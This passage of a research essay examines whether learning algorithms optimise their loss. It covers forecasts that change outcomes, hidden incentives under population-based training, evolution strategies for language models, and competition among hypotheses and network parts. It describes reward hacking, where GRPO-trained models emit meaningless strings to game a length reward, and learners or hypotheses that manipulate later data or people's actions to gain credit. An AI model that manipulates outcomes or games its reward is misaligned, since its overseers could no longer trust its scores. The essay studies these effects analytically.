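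Suppose instead that the program publishes 0.60 for a long run of concerts, then 0.65 for an equally long run, and keeps the forecast with the lower average loss. Customers respond to whichever forecast they see, so the averages approach 0.240 and 0.235, and the program keeps 0.65. By repeating the comparison, it moves to 0.70 and so on up to 1. This is hill-climbing with one stored hypothesis, and it lowers the designers' loss, including the forecast's effect on customers.

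Finnveden expected a learner that "just tries things until something works" to end up looking for fixed points, which are self-fulfilling forecasts. In this example, the learner instead moves away from the only fixed point and ends at the inaccurate forecast of 1. The gradient rule, which he had set aside as complicated, finds the fixed point.

**Random jumps.** Finnveden's cruder learner is equally likely to jump up or down, by a distance proportional to its loss. Suppose that it measures the average loss at its current forecast before each jump, that the jumps are small, and that it bounces back whenever a jump would carry it past 0 or 1. It makes smaller jumps where its loss is lower, so it takes longer to leave those places. A random walk needs four times as many jumps to cross an interval when the jumps are half as long. The loss is 0.30 near p = 0 and 0.20 near p = 1, so jumps near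 0 are 1.5 times as long, and the learner spends 1.5², or 2.25, times as long near 1 as near 0. Over a long run, its forecast is above 0.5 for 60 percent of the time, and its average loss is about 0.243, compared with 0.25 for forecasts drawn evenly at random.

This is a weak preference for low loss, and the learner never settles. The preference also depends on a detail that Finnveden left open. If the learner jumps after every concert, by a distance proportional to its loss on that concert, it spends the most time near 0.5, about three times as long as near 1, even though its expected loss is higher at 0.5. This happens because a forecast of 0.5 always loses 0.25, whereas a forecast of 1 usually loses nothing but sometimes loses 1, which causes a large jump.

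Finnveden's intuition works better when a forecast can make its own outcome certain. Suppose a concert sells out with probability exactly equal to the forecast, p. Every forecast is then accurate, and the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is zero at 0 and at 1. The trial rule moves in the direction that reduces this loss until it reaches one of those ends. The random-jump learner slows down as it approaches either end and eventually stays close to one of them. The frozen-outcome rule has an average step of zero everywhere, but its individual steps shrink to zero only at the ends, so chance eventually takes it to 0 or 1. If it starts at 0.7, it ends at 1 in 70 percent of runs.

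### What trials cost

Trials need far more data than gradients with frozen outcomes. The loss on a single concert has a standard deviation of about 0.10 when the forecast is 0.60 and about 0.15 when it is 0.65, but the two average losses differ by only 0.005. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the program would have to publish each of the two forecasts for about 4,900 concerts. With one concert a week, a single comparison would take almost 190 years.

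The frozen-outcome rule gets more information from each concert, because every outcome shows which way the forecast missed. At a forecast of 0.9, about 33 concerts are enough for its average step to be twice the standard error. The trial rule could work with shorter runs, but it would often keep the worse forecast, and its forecast would sometimes move away from 1 before reaching it.

Outcomes also have to respond within the trial. Suppose customers react to forecasts from the past few months, and the program tries each new forecast only briefly. It has been publishing 0.9, so 75 percent of concerts sell out during the trial whatever it publishes. A trial forecast of 0.85 then has an expected loss of 0.1975, compared with 0.21 for 0.9, so the program keeps 0.85. Once customers have adjusted, the loss at 0.85 rises to 0.215, which is higher than the 0.21 the program started with. If the program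 continues this way, it moves down to around 0.6 and stays there. The same trial rule can therefore end at the optimal forecast or the stable one, depending on how quickly customers react.

### Policy gradients

A learner can also estimate the full slope of its loss without separate long trials, by making its output slightly random. Methods that do this are called *policy gradients*. Suppose the program stores a central forecast m and each week publishes either m + 0.05 or m − 0.05, chosen by a coin toss. After the concert, it moves m away from the forecast it published, by a distance proportional to the loss.

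The program moves m away from both forecasts, because losses are never negative. But at m = 0.6 the expected loss is 0.245 for the lower forecast and 0.235 for the higher, so it moves m slightly further from the lower forecast. On average m therefore rises, in proportion to the true slope of −0.1. The program doesn't need a model of how customers react, because the losses it compares already include the effect of their reaction.

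Demski describes the same effect with a company that gives its chief executive a fraction of each quarter's earnings without knowing whether he deserves it. The bonuses will sometimes reward bad decisions, but these errors should cancel over time. In the concert program, a typical single update is about 50 times as large as the average update, so the cancelling takes a long time. Subtracting a running average of past losses reduces the ratio to about 22.

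Treutlein and Hudson note that policy gradients would lead a forecaster to the performatively optimal prediction, as would trying forecasts at random, estimating the score of each one and picking the best. Stochastic gradient descent can carry out both methods, as Finnveden pointed out at the end of his exchange with Maxwell. So an observer who knows only that engineers trained a system with stochastic gradient descent can't tell whether the training took account of the system's influence. The observer also needs to know how they computed the gradient and which later results they included in the loss.

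### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a second layer of training can bring back effects that the first layer ignores. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the change would improve performance but the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there. Engineers may rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing why it does.

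They built two very simple problems, called unit tests. In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, both with an average of zero. The first number has no variance in the next round if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, and variance σ² otherwise. Raising the second prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² in the next round, so it reduces total error whenever σ² is more than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't account for this benefit. The average gradient for the second prediction is twice the prediction, so updates move it toward zero on average.

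In the reinforcement learning test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Constant cooperation gives 0 per round, and constant defection gives −0.5. The learner has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting, and trains by a policy gradient that counts only the current reward. It passes the test if it learns to defect.

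Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*. This method runs several learners in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed by manipulating the next round in the supervised test or cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the loss, the rewards and the inner update rule had not changed.

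The learners also failed when the interval was a single round and the outer loop compared only their latest rewards, so a longer time horizon is not the only possible reason. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One of them switches to defecting and scores 0.5, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round the copy scores 0.5, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector scores −0.5. One round later both defectors score −0.5, and the outer loop begins to replace them with copies of the cooperators. Selection favours cooperation here because a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, and its latest reward includes the benefit of having done so.

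These failures didn't depend on copying the best members of a population. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the population-based outer loop with a policy gradient on the sum of recent rewards, learners again cooperated, though only when the sum covered more than one round. The failures may therefore be relevant to learners that keep only one hypothesis, even though population-based training keeps many.

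They also tested *Q-learning*, which estimates the reward of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. Ten of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time. The learners kept one estimate for each action and did not record their previous move. A learner that tends to repeat itself mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5. Its estimate for cooperating therefore includes rewards due to its previous move. Every learner defected when the experiment did not start with an artificial memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation, so the experiment shows that such failures can occur but not how common they are.

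Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive in that environment benefits, so the cooperator gains no advantage over its rivals. A population whose members shared one published prediction would spread the benefits in a similar way. In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training and made every Q-learner pass. The exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

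Context swapping didn't work in a larger simulation of a news site, where showing people articles on a topic increases their interest in it and people who dislike what they see visit less often. With 20 recommenders and an interval of ten steps, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers sooner. The additional shift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, and context swapping made no significant difference to it. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this problem, because the copies of the site diverge and a recommender that suits one may not suit another.

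Some shift was certain in the news simulation because the researchers had built it into the model, so the evidence is the difference that the outer loop made. The unit tests isolate the cause better. Apart from the learning rate, the learners in those tests had only one or two adjustable numbers and couldn't have contained a plan to manipulate anything, so selection among them was enough to produce the behaviour.

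Many ordinary engineering practices are also outer loops. An engineer might train several recommenders with frozen outcomes, watch how each performs with live users for a month and keep the best. The results include any effect on users that appears within the month. Treutlein and Hudson describe a similar case, an automated search over training settings that scores each setting by its accumulated loss. They expect such a search to favour learning algorithms that use their own influence. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma unit test to language models.

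### Evolution strategies in language models

Until recently, trial-based search over all the weights of a large language model seemed impractical. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first success with models of billions of weights. Its *evolution strategy* makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original weights toward the copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below. Despite the name, this is single-hypothesis local search, because only one set of weights remains after each update.

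Apart from a rescaling of the scores, the average update is the gradient of a smoothed reward, the average reward over nearby weight settings. The method obtains this gradient without differentiating anything. For the concert program, it would be equivalent to the policy gradient above, because the forecast is the only adjustable number. In a language model the two methods differ, because a policy gradient adds randomness to each word of the answer, while an evolution strategy adds it to the weights.

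Qiu and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, on a task in which the model must write an arithmetic expression with a given value. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. On one model with 3 billion weights, the evolution strategy raised accuracy from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, while the best policy-gradient result was 32.5 percent.

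In another experiment, they rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking whether the answers were right. If the shortest correct answer is "Red", any three characters earn full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy had no such penalty and never did this in the reported runs, although their average reward was about as high. The same reward and starting model therefore led to different behaviour under different update rules.

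Qiu and colleagues suggest that smoothing accounts for the difference, because a trick earns little smoothed reward unless most nearby weight settings also produce it. They acknowledge that direct evidence is still missing. Also, the model's answers can't change later questions in the arithmetic and answer-length tasks, so these tasks show that the update rule matters but don't test whether the rule responds to the model's influence on the data.

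*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It aims to make a model's statements about what it knows match its answers to direct questions, so the score depends on two separate conversations. Gradient descent on individual examples treats each conversation as an independent input and can't assign credit across both. The researchers used an evolution strategy, which runs each altered model through both conversations before scoring it. A policy gradient with a joint reward could in principle assign credit across both too, so the credit assignment depends on which results the score covers.

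This flexibility has a drawback in evolution strategies, as it does in the trial rule. With 3 billion weights and 30 noisy copies, each update is about 10,000 times as long as the learning rate, but the part along the true slope of the smoothed reward averages at most the learning rate. Almost all of each step is therefore random movement in directions that hardly affect the reward, and this movement accumulates over training.

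The measurements are consistent with this account. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that the method was competitive with GRPO on the trained task but gradually damaged an earlier skill, and moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured a smaller gap in four models, whose weights ended 40.7 to 44.1 times as far from their starting values as under GRPO. It attributes part of this distance to a random walk in directions with little effect on reward. Qiu and colleagues had found that their models stayed close to the original model's behaviour, but they checked this on questions similar to those used in training, where damage to unrelated skills might not appear.

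### Which feedback belongs to which decision

Demski argues that any learner needs some assumption about which feedback belongs to which decision. When a learner makes predictions, each outcome gives it a direction of improvement "for free". A learner that chooses actions gets no such direction, because a reward doesn't identify which past action caused it, and the learner never observes the rewards that other actions would have brought. Demski calls this difference the "gradient gap".

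When forecasts change sales, the concert program can estimate the full slope only through trials or a model of its customers. Otherwise, it has to use the direction available without them, which leads to 0.6.

Demski says that methods that learn without a model make other assumptions. Many assume, as in Shah's explanation, that no action in one episode affects rewards in another. Others assume that the environment keeps returning to the same situations, so the effects of earlier actions fade. Demski thinks, but isn't certain, that policy gradients outside episodes also need this second assumption. *Actor-critic* methods instead learn to predict total future reward and credit an action when that prediction rises. They don't need episodes, but their predictor is a kind of model.

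He also discusses a learner, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that decides how long to evaluate each change to its strategy. If its average reward since a change is below its lifetime average, it undoes the change. This method requires neither episodes nor recurring situations. But if the environment subtracts a steadily growing amount from every reward, each new strategy looks worse than earlier ones, and the learner can no longer learn.

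The trial rule for concerts has the same weakness. Suppose the loss rises by 0.001 a week for reasons unrelated to the forecast, and the program publishes each forecast for ten weeks. This rise adds 0.01 to the average loss of the second forecast relative to the first, which outweighs the 0.005 gained by moving 0.05 closer to 1. The program will therefore tend to reject improvements even if sampling noise is negligible. Choosing between the two forecasts at random each week would remove this bias, but only if each forecast affects only its own concert.

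Evolution is Demski's counterexample to the claim that learning to act requires a model. It adjusts organisms directly by their reproductive success, without predicting anything. He points out that AI designers can't simply copy this, because a breeder of programs has to decide which ones count as successful. An animal can't use evolution's feedback within its own lifetime either, since that feedback consists largely of which animals die. He therefore conjectures that learning to act usually needs two layers, one that learns to predict and one that uses the predictions to assign credit. He presents this as speculation, without claiming that it is highly probable.

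The weaker claim, that a learner needs some assumption about credit, has better support, because changing the assumption can change where a learner ends up. Suppose that each concert's sales depend on the previous week's forecast, and the program uses the policy gradient with weekly coin tosses. If it credits each forecast only with the loss from its own week, the average slope is p − 0.6 and the program settles around 0.6. If it also credits each forecast with the following week's loss, this adds 0.5 − p to the slope, making it −0.1 for every p, so the program moves to 1.

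## Whether parts of one hypothesis compete as separate hypotheses do

The concert program failed to lower its loss because its update left out part of the gradient. Competition may also cause such failures. A many-hypothesis learner shifts weight toward whichever hypothesis predicts better than the others, and this can make the learner as a whole predict worse. *Partial Agency* suggests that the parts of a single network compete in a similar way.

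### Free riders

Suppose a forecasting program holds two hypotheses and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. Rounds come in pairs. On the first round of each pair, a manipulating hypothesis distorts its forecast in a way that makes the second round easy to predict. This makes the forecast less accurate, so the hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.4 to the actual outcome, while the other assigns 0.5. On the second round, both assign 0.9. Without the manipulation, both would assign 0.5 on every round.

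Under logarithmic loss, a program that always published the manipulating hypothesis's forecast would lose 1.02 per pair, compared with 1.39 without manipulation. But Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, on the hard round and leaves them unchanged on the easy one. After ten pairs, even odds fall to about 0.11, a weight of just under 10 percent. If the manipulation works only while its hypothesis has at least 10 percent of the weight, it stops working at that point, and the program's loss per pair, which had fallen from 0.90 to 0.82, rises to 1.39.

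The rival is a free rider, because it benefits from the easy rounds without contributing to them. Demski applied the same reasoning to Solomonoff induction in his reply to Shah. Ordinary regret does not reveal this problem, because on the outcomes that occurred, the program's total loss exceeds that of its better hypothesis by at most ln 2, about 0.69. But its policy regret grows by about 0.36 with every pair after the manipulation stops.

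### Hypotheses that make outcomes harder to predict

A hypothesis can also gain weight by making its rivals predict worse. In Demski's February 2020 example, a Bayesian predictor's hypotheses can write to a diagnostic log. People read the log and pay more attention to entries from hypotheses with more weight. An entry that made the world more predictable would help every hypothesis, so Bayes' rule would not favour the one that wrote it. But an entry such as a stock tip could lead people to do something that only the hypothesis that wrote it would predict.

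Suppose two hypotheses would each assign probability 0.9 to whatever happens next. The first then writes a log entry that changes events, so that it assigns 0.6 to what happens and the second assigns 0.1. The first now predicts worse than before, yet its odds against the second rise sixfold every round. The program's loss per round approaches 0.51, whereas it would have been 0.11 if nobody had read the log.

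A reader objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is just an event and can't act. Demski answered that in a working system each hypothesis could be a program that does various things. Such a program "wants" a better score only in the sense that programs that behave this way tend to accumulate weight, so the argument doesn't require hypotheses to have motives. He added that a separate log isn't necessary if people act on the forecasts themselves, although the examples then become less clear.

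The biological analogy is a gene that makes its carriers release a toxic gas, which harms them slightly less than it harms other members of the species. Suppose s is the share of carriers, and carriers leave 1.1 − 0.3s offspring each while the others leave 1.1 − 0.4s. Carriers always leave more offspring than the others, so their share rises toward 1. The average number of offspring falls from 1.1 toward 0.8, and the species dies out. Demski thinks such cases are rare in nature, because a gene can't easily harm organisms that don't carry it. The Bayesian model has no equivalent of extinction, because its weights always sum to one.

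Free riders can appear here too. A third hypothesis that predicted the effects of the log entries but wrote none itself would gain as much weight from them as the hypothesis that wrote them. If writing entries doesn't reduce accuracy, the odds between these two stay constant and the manipulation continues. If it reduces accuracy even slightly, the free rider gradually displaces the hypothesis that writes.

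### The replicator equation

Biologists describe selection with the *replicator equation*. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in a population and fᵢ its fitness, or rate of reproduction. If generations are separate, the share of type i in the next generation is

xᵢfᵢ / f̄,

where f̄ is the population's average fitness. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches this term by term with Bayes' rule. The weight of a hypothesis corresponds to the share of a type, and the probability that it gave to what happened corresponds to fitness. For the three-hypothesis rain program on a wet day, the fitnesses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the formula gives the same new weights as Bayes' rule did.

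Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator equation in which fitness does not depend on the makeup of the population. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) calls it "an extra simple case" for this reason.

The continuous version of the equation is dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄). *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) points out that dividing by xᵢ gives the growth rate of the logarithm of each share, fᵢ − f̄. The log odds between types i and j therefore change at the rate fᵢ − fⱼ. A benefit that adds equally to both fitnesses cancels out of this difference, which is the free-rider argument.

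If every fᵢ is constant, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness, Σxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)². For a Bayesian learner whose outcomes come from a fixed source, a hypothesis's fitness is the negative of its expected logarithmic loss. With losses averaged over outcomes in this way, the weighted average of the hypotheses' expected losses falls until all the weight is on the best ones.

When fitness depends on the shares, the change in average fitness has a second term, Σxᵢ(dfᵢ/dt). This term can be negative and larger in size than the variance, so that average fitness falls, as it does for the toxic gas. But if each fᵢ is the slope of a single function V with respect to xᵢ, then V still rises, at a rate equal to the variance of fitness. Such a V exists when type i's share affects type j's fitness exactly as much as j's share affects i's, the symmetry that the potential test requires.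 In a rock-paper-scissors contest among three types, the two effects have opposite signs, and the shares can cycle forever, like the concert forecasts.

A population x̂ is *evolutionarily stable* if x̂·f(x) is greater than x·f(x) for every other population x near it. Harper proves that if x̂ contains every type, the divergence Σx̂ᵢ ln(x̂ᵢ/xᵢ) falls along all nearby paths if and only if x̂ is evolutionarily stable. This follows because the divergence changes at the rate x·f(x) − x̂·f(x), which is negative exactly when the stability condition holds. The divergence is therefore a Lyapunov function near a stable x̂, but an observer must already know where the population will settle to write it down.

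Some researchers doubt that the analogy explains much. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) says that it has so far provided little more than a match of labels. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) says that the analogy covers only selection without mutation in infinite populations. Many systems obey the replicator equation without performing Bayesian inference. The shared mathematics still shows that the quantity a Bayesian learner had been increasing can stop rising once the learner's weights affect the outcomes. It doesn't directly show anything about gradient descent, which changes its hypothesis and has no shares to adjust.

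### Evolving populations

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, a reader named Ofer argued that evolutionary algorithms would tend to escape myopia. He reasoned that a parameter value that made later questions easier would lower later losses and so be more likely to survive into the final model.

Demski replied with the example of a population that answers a stream of questions. Members that answer correctly may reproduce, and some of the others die. If members with a large value of one parameter make the next question easier, they make it easier for every member, so the large value doesn't become more common. Ofer agreed that his example was wrong, and in November 2019 he added a note to his original comment withdrawing the argument.

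Demski's reply depends on the whole population sharing the benefit when one member makes later rounds easier. Population-based training did undo myopia in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, but there each learner received the later gain itself unless context swapping passed it to another. So an evolving population can escape myopia if the members that make later rounds easier benefit more than their rivals.

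### Kosoy's two-outcome model

In a comment on John Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, described a Bayesian learner that changes its outcomes even though none of its hypotheses manipulates anything. In each round, the learner announces A with probability p, its current estimate of how often A happens, and otherwise announces B. A happens 99 percent of the time when it announces A, and B always happens when it announces B. Each of its hypotheses is a fixed frequency of A, so none allows for the effect of the announcement.

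Kosoy argues that this learner ends up announcing B in every round if its initial weights cover every range of frequencies. If it announces B in a fraction f of rounds, B happens in a fraction f + 0.01(1 − f), which is slightly more than f. The learner then raises its estimate for B and announces it more often, which makes B more frequent still.

The process is very slow. If the learner starts with equal weight on all frequencies, its estimate after n rounds is the number of As plus one, divided by n + 2. On average, this estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.01). It drops from 0.5 to about 0.44 in the first million rounds, and each later halving of the estimate requires about 10³⁰ times as many rounds.

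Kosoy attributes the result to positive feedback, in which a self-fulfilling hypothesis produces more evidence for itself the more often the learner samples it. The result doesn't require competing hypotheses, though. The estimate after n rounds moves 1/(n + 3) of the way toward the next outcome. A program that stored only the estimate and the round count would make the same announcements with the same probabilities, so in this model a learner with one hypothesis behaves the same way as a learner with many.

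The learner reaches the lowest possible loss in Kosoy's example, but a small change shows that this is a coincidence. Suppose announcing B produces B only 98 percent of the time. The learner would then eventually settle where A happens in two-thirds of rounds, with a logarithmic loss of 0.64 per round. If it instead held its estimate at 0.99, it would announce A in nearly every round and nearly always be right, with a loss of about 0.10 per round.

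### Parts of a single network

Demski had doubts about applying his argument about harmful log entries to gradient descent, but he suggested that parts of a network might compete for control as Bayesian hypotheses do. A commenter asked how they could compete, especially on a training set, since gradient descent would presumably remove neurons that passed on bad input. Demski accepted that his argument doesn't apply if the training data offer no opportunity for manipulation, and said it mainly concerns online learning.

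For fixed data, the descent inequality answers the commenter's question. Divide the weights into any set of parts, and let gₖ be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the weights in part k. A gradient step of size η changes the loss by about

−η Σ‖gₖ‖².

To first order in the step size η, no part's change can increase the loss. Changing one part may alter the slopes for other parts, but this affects the loss only at order η². So with small enough steps on the full data, competition between parts cannot stop the total loss from falling.

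One part of a hypothesis can still limit another's growth while the loss falls. Suppose a program's forecast is the sum of two products, each of three weights, and the right answer is always 1. The weights in the first product all start at 0.1 and those in the second at 0.08, so the first product supplies 66 percent of the initial forecast. Under small gradient steps, both products grow only while there is error left to correct. The first grows proportionally faster and removes most of the error before the second has grown much. By the end of training, the first product supplies about 98 percent of the forecast.

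The other case is a network that influences later data. In Krueger and colleagues' supervised test, ordinary gradient descent did not learn to manipulate the next round, even though no other part received the credit for making it easier. The stop-gradient was enough to prevent the manipulation without competition between parts. If the update instead follows the full slope of the total loss, a weight that makes later rounds easier gets credit for all of the gain, no matter how many other parts also benefit.

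*Partial Agency* describes one situation in which rival parts matter. A part that makes a sacrifice on an earlier question to make a later one easy may, by chance, also help to answer the later question. The update for that question then strengthens the part. Demski calls this fragile because other parts that can give the same easy answer without the earlier sacrifice may take over.

A program with two weights, w and v, shows how. It answers two questions in turn. The weight w moves the first answer off target, which adds a loss of ½w². The second answer is w + v, and its loss is half the squared error. The correct second answer is 1 if w is at least 0.2, and otherwise 1 or −1 at random.

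If v stays at zero, the updates for the two questions balance at w = 0.5, and the total loss is 0.25. If v also learns, it grows and comes to determine the second answer. This leaves less error to keep w high, so w shrinks. The total loss drops to about 0.03 before w falls below 0.2 and the second question becomes a coin toss. The loss then jumps to about 0.9 and, with small steps, settles near 0.5, twice the loss without v. So free riding can occur inside one network, but in this example it requires both an influence on later data and a manipulating weight that was getting credit by accident.

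Demski also imagined a part that sometimes passes on bad input but keeps its place by bringing about situations that the other parts predict badly. Evan Hubinger thought a simple part could start writing unpredictable messages by chance and then gain from predicting them, but only if the network had to predict the messages directly rather than some complicated human reaction to them. Neither offered an experiment. Demski's more formal example for gradient descent involves no rivalry. In it, the loss depends on a network's output and on an internal number that the update ignores, and the two can keep changing in response to each other forever.

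### Classifier systems

Researchers working on *classifier systems*, which learn sets of rules, had to choose whether to reward single rules or whole sets. *The Credit Assignment Problem* says John Holland began this work in the 1970s. In his approach, later called the Michigan style, individual rules competed. A rule that produced a good output received a reward and passed part of it back to the rules that had activated it. This scheme was called the *bucket brigade*. Demski compares the approach to a company that promotes good employees and fires bad ones.

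The bucket brigade was vulnerable to parasites. Suppose a useful rule passes a tenth of its reward to every rule that activates it. A parasite that also activates it receives a tenth, even if the useful rule would have fired without it. Researchers found this hard to prevent, and some moved to Pittsburgh-style systems, in which whole rule sets compete and each set is kept or discarded as a whole.

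Demski considers backpropagation the correct way to do what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Like a Michigan system, it gives each small part its own credit, but it derives that credit from the whole network's loss. If the useful rule would have fired anyway, the slope of the loss with respect to the parasite's strength is zero, so the parasite gets no credit. This protection covers only effects included in the gradient, so the program with weights w and v could still lose its easy question.

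### Competition measured inside networks

Much of the talk about competition between parts of a network comes from the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the claim that a new network contains some subnetworks, called "winning tickets", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. Researchers have to train and prune the full network before they can identify the tickets. The hypothesis is about what these subnetworks can learn alone, so it doesn't establish that they compete during ordinary training or that each has its own score, as Bayesian hypotheses do.

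Later studies measured competition directly, but only on fixed data, so they don't test whether one part would manipulate events at another's expense. Ding and colleagues trained small networks on clock arithmetic. On a 59-hour clock, for example, 40 plus 30 is 11. Such networks place the numbers around circles, and a 59-hour clock allows 29 circles, depending on how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The random starting weights contain traces of all 29, but only three to five usually survive training.

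Circles that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When Ding and colleagues made one circle much stronger at the start, it nearly always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. The surviving circles also depended on one another. A network with only one circle could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

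The competition depended on *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without it, all the circles survived and the network failed on new sums. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. The circles then compete because each adds to the penalty while they all reduce the same errors. Small steps lower this fixed sum even as most of the circles disappear. (With adaptive optimisers, the equivalence can fail.)

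In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that frequencies compete within each neuron. They trained a network of 512 neurons to do addition on a 23-hour clock. Each neuron started with a mixture of 11 frequencies and ended with one. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the frequency with the strongest start and the best-aligned phase grows exponentially faster than the others in its neuron. Different neurons ended with different frequencies, so all 11 remained in the network as a whole, and combining many neurons cancelled their individual errors. Gradient flow on a single loss drives the competition in every neuron, which is evidence for a shared objective.

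He and colleagues also study *grokking*, in which a network suddenly succeeds on new cases long after it has memorised its training set. They attribute it to competition between loss minimisation and weight decay, which are two terms in the training objective rather than parts of the network.

Competition within a network can closely resemble the replicator equation. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) studies an idealised network trained on one expected loss. At several stages, two of its components, a and b, approximately follow

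da/dt = a(C + κ(1 − a)), db/dt = bC,

where κ is positive and C is a growth rate that they share. The logarithm of a/b therefore grows at the rate κ(1 − a), and C cancels just as a shared benefit does in Bayes' rule. While a is below 1, it gains on b whether both are growing or shrinking. Yet both components belong to a network that is descending one loss, so dynamics of this kind don't show that a learner lacks an objective.

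The most detailed study of rival strategies is *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), which trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two labelled characters and a third to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The network could find the matching character and copy its label. This is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. The network could also memorise each class's label and pick that label from the two in the input.

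Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in test inputs to see which strategy was dominant. In-context learning was dominant at first, and then the memorising strategy gradually replaced it. The two strategies competed for the first layer but shared the second. When the data allowed only in-context learning, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original data and ended up memorising. So the strategy that replaced in-context learning had also helped it to appear, which doesn't happen between Bayesian hypotheses with fixed forecasts.

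Singh and colleagues reproduced this rise and fall with gradient descent on one explicit loss. The loss multiplies the errors of the two strategies, which share some of their components, and adds a penalty for using both at once. An offset makes the slower strategy slightly better in the long run. One strategy can therefore appear and then disappear while the same fixed loss keeps decreasing.

The model also implies that in-context learning should persist if it is as good as memorising in the long run, because it develops faster. Singh and colleagues tested this prediction by making the matching character in the input identical to the one the network had to label, which made in-context learning easier without changing the memorising strategy. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer, but that evidence is weaker because in-context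 learning had not fully faded there by the end of training even on the original data.

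## What each answer implies for predicting learned behaviour

To predict how a network will behave before they train it, engineers can work out which hypothesis has the lowest loss and expect training to find it. They can also accept that many hypotheses have nearly the lowest loss, and expect training to find whichever kind is most common or simplest. Or they can follow the updates from the starting weights.

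If the learner optimises its loss, engineers can predict its behaviour by looking for the hypothesis with the lowest loss, at least when outcomes don't depend on the hypothesis and the learner gets near a global minimum. If it optimises a different quantity, it makes sense to count hypotheses. In Chaudhari and Soatto's steady state, for example, a wide valley holds more probability than a narrow one of the same depth, so width matters as well as loss. If the learner optimises no fixed quantity, engineers have to follow its path from one hypothesis to the next, which is also possible under the other two views but takes more work.

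### Looking for the lowest loss

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a system trained on reward with policy gradients won't necessarily end up pursuing reward. Many people expect it to, because a policy that pursued reward would collect the most. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward.

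Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened any such motive. Turner expects that if the robot later learns what the button does, it will still care mainly about trash. It may even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would change it into a robot that collects less trash.

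His argument against reasoning from selection is more general. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet humans don't make fitness their overriding aim. So we can't conclude that a trained system pursues something just because training selected for it.

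In the comments, one reader agreed that gradient descent doesn't find optimal policies but thought Turner had gone too far. The reader argued that if one model has a lower loss than another, that is already a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn it. A policy that chooses actions by their expected reward will score better than one that tries to complete the task whenever something other than completing the task earns more reward. The reader said this does happen in practice, because trainers would have to take extraordinary care to reward exactly the right behaviour.

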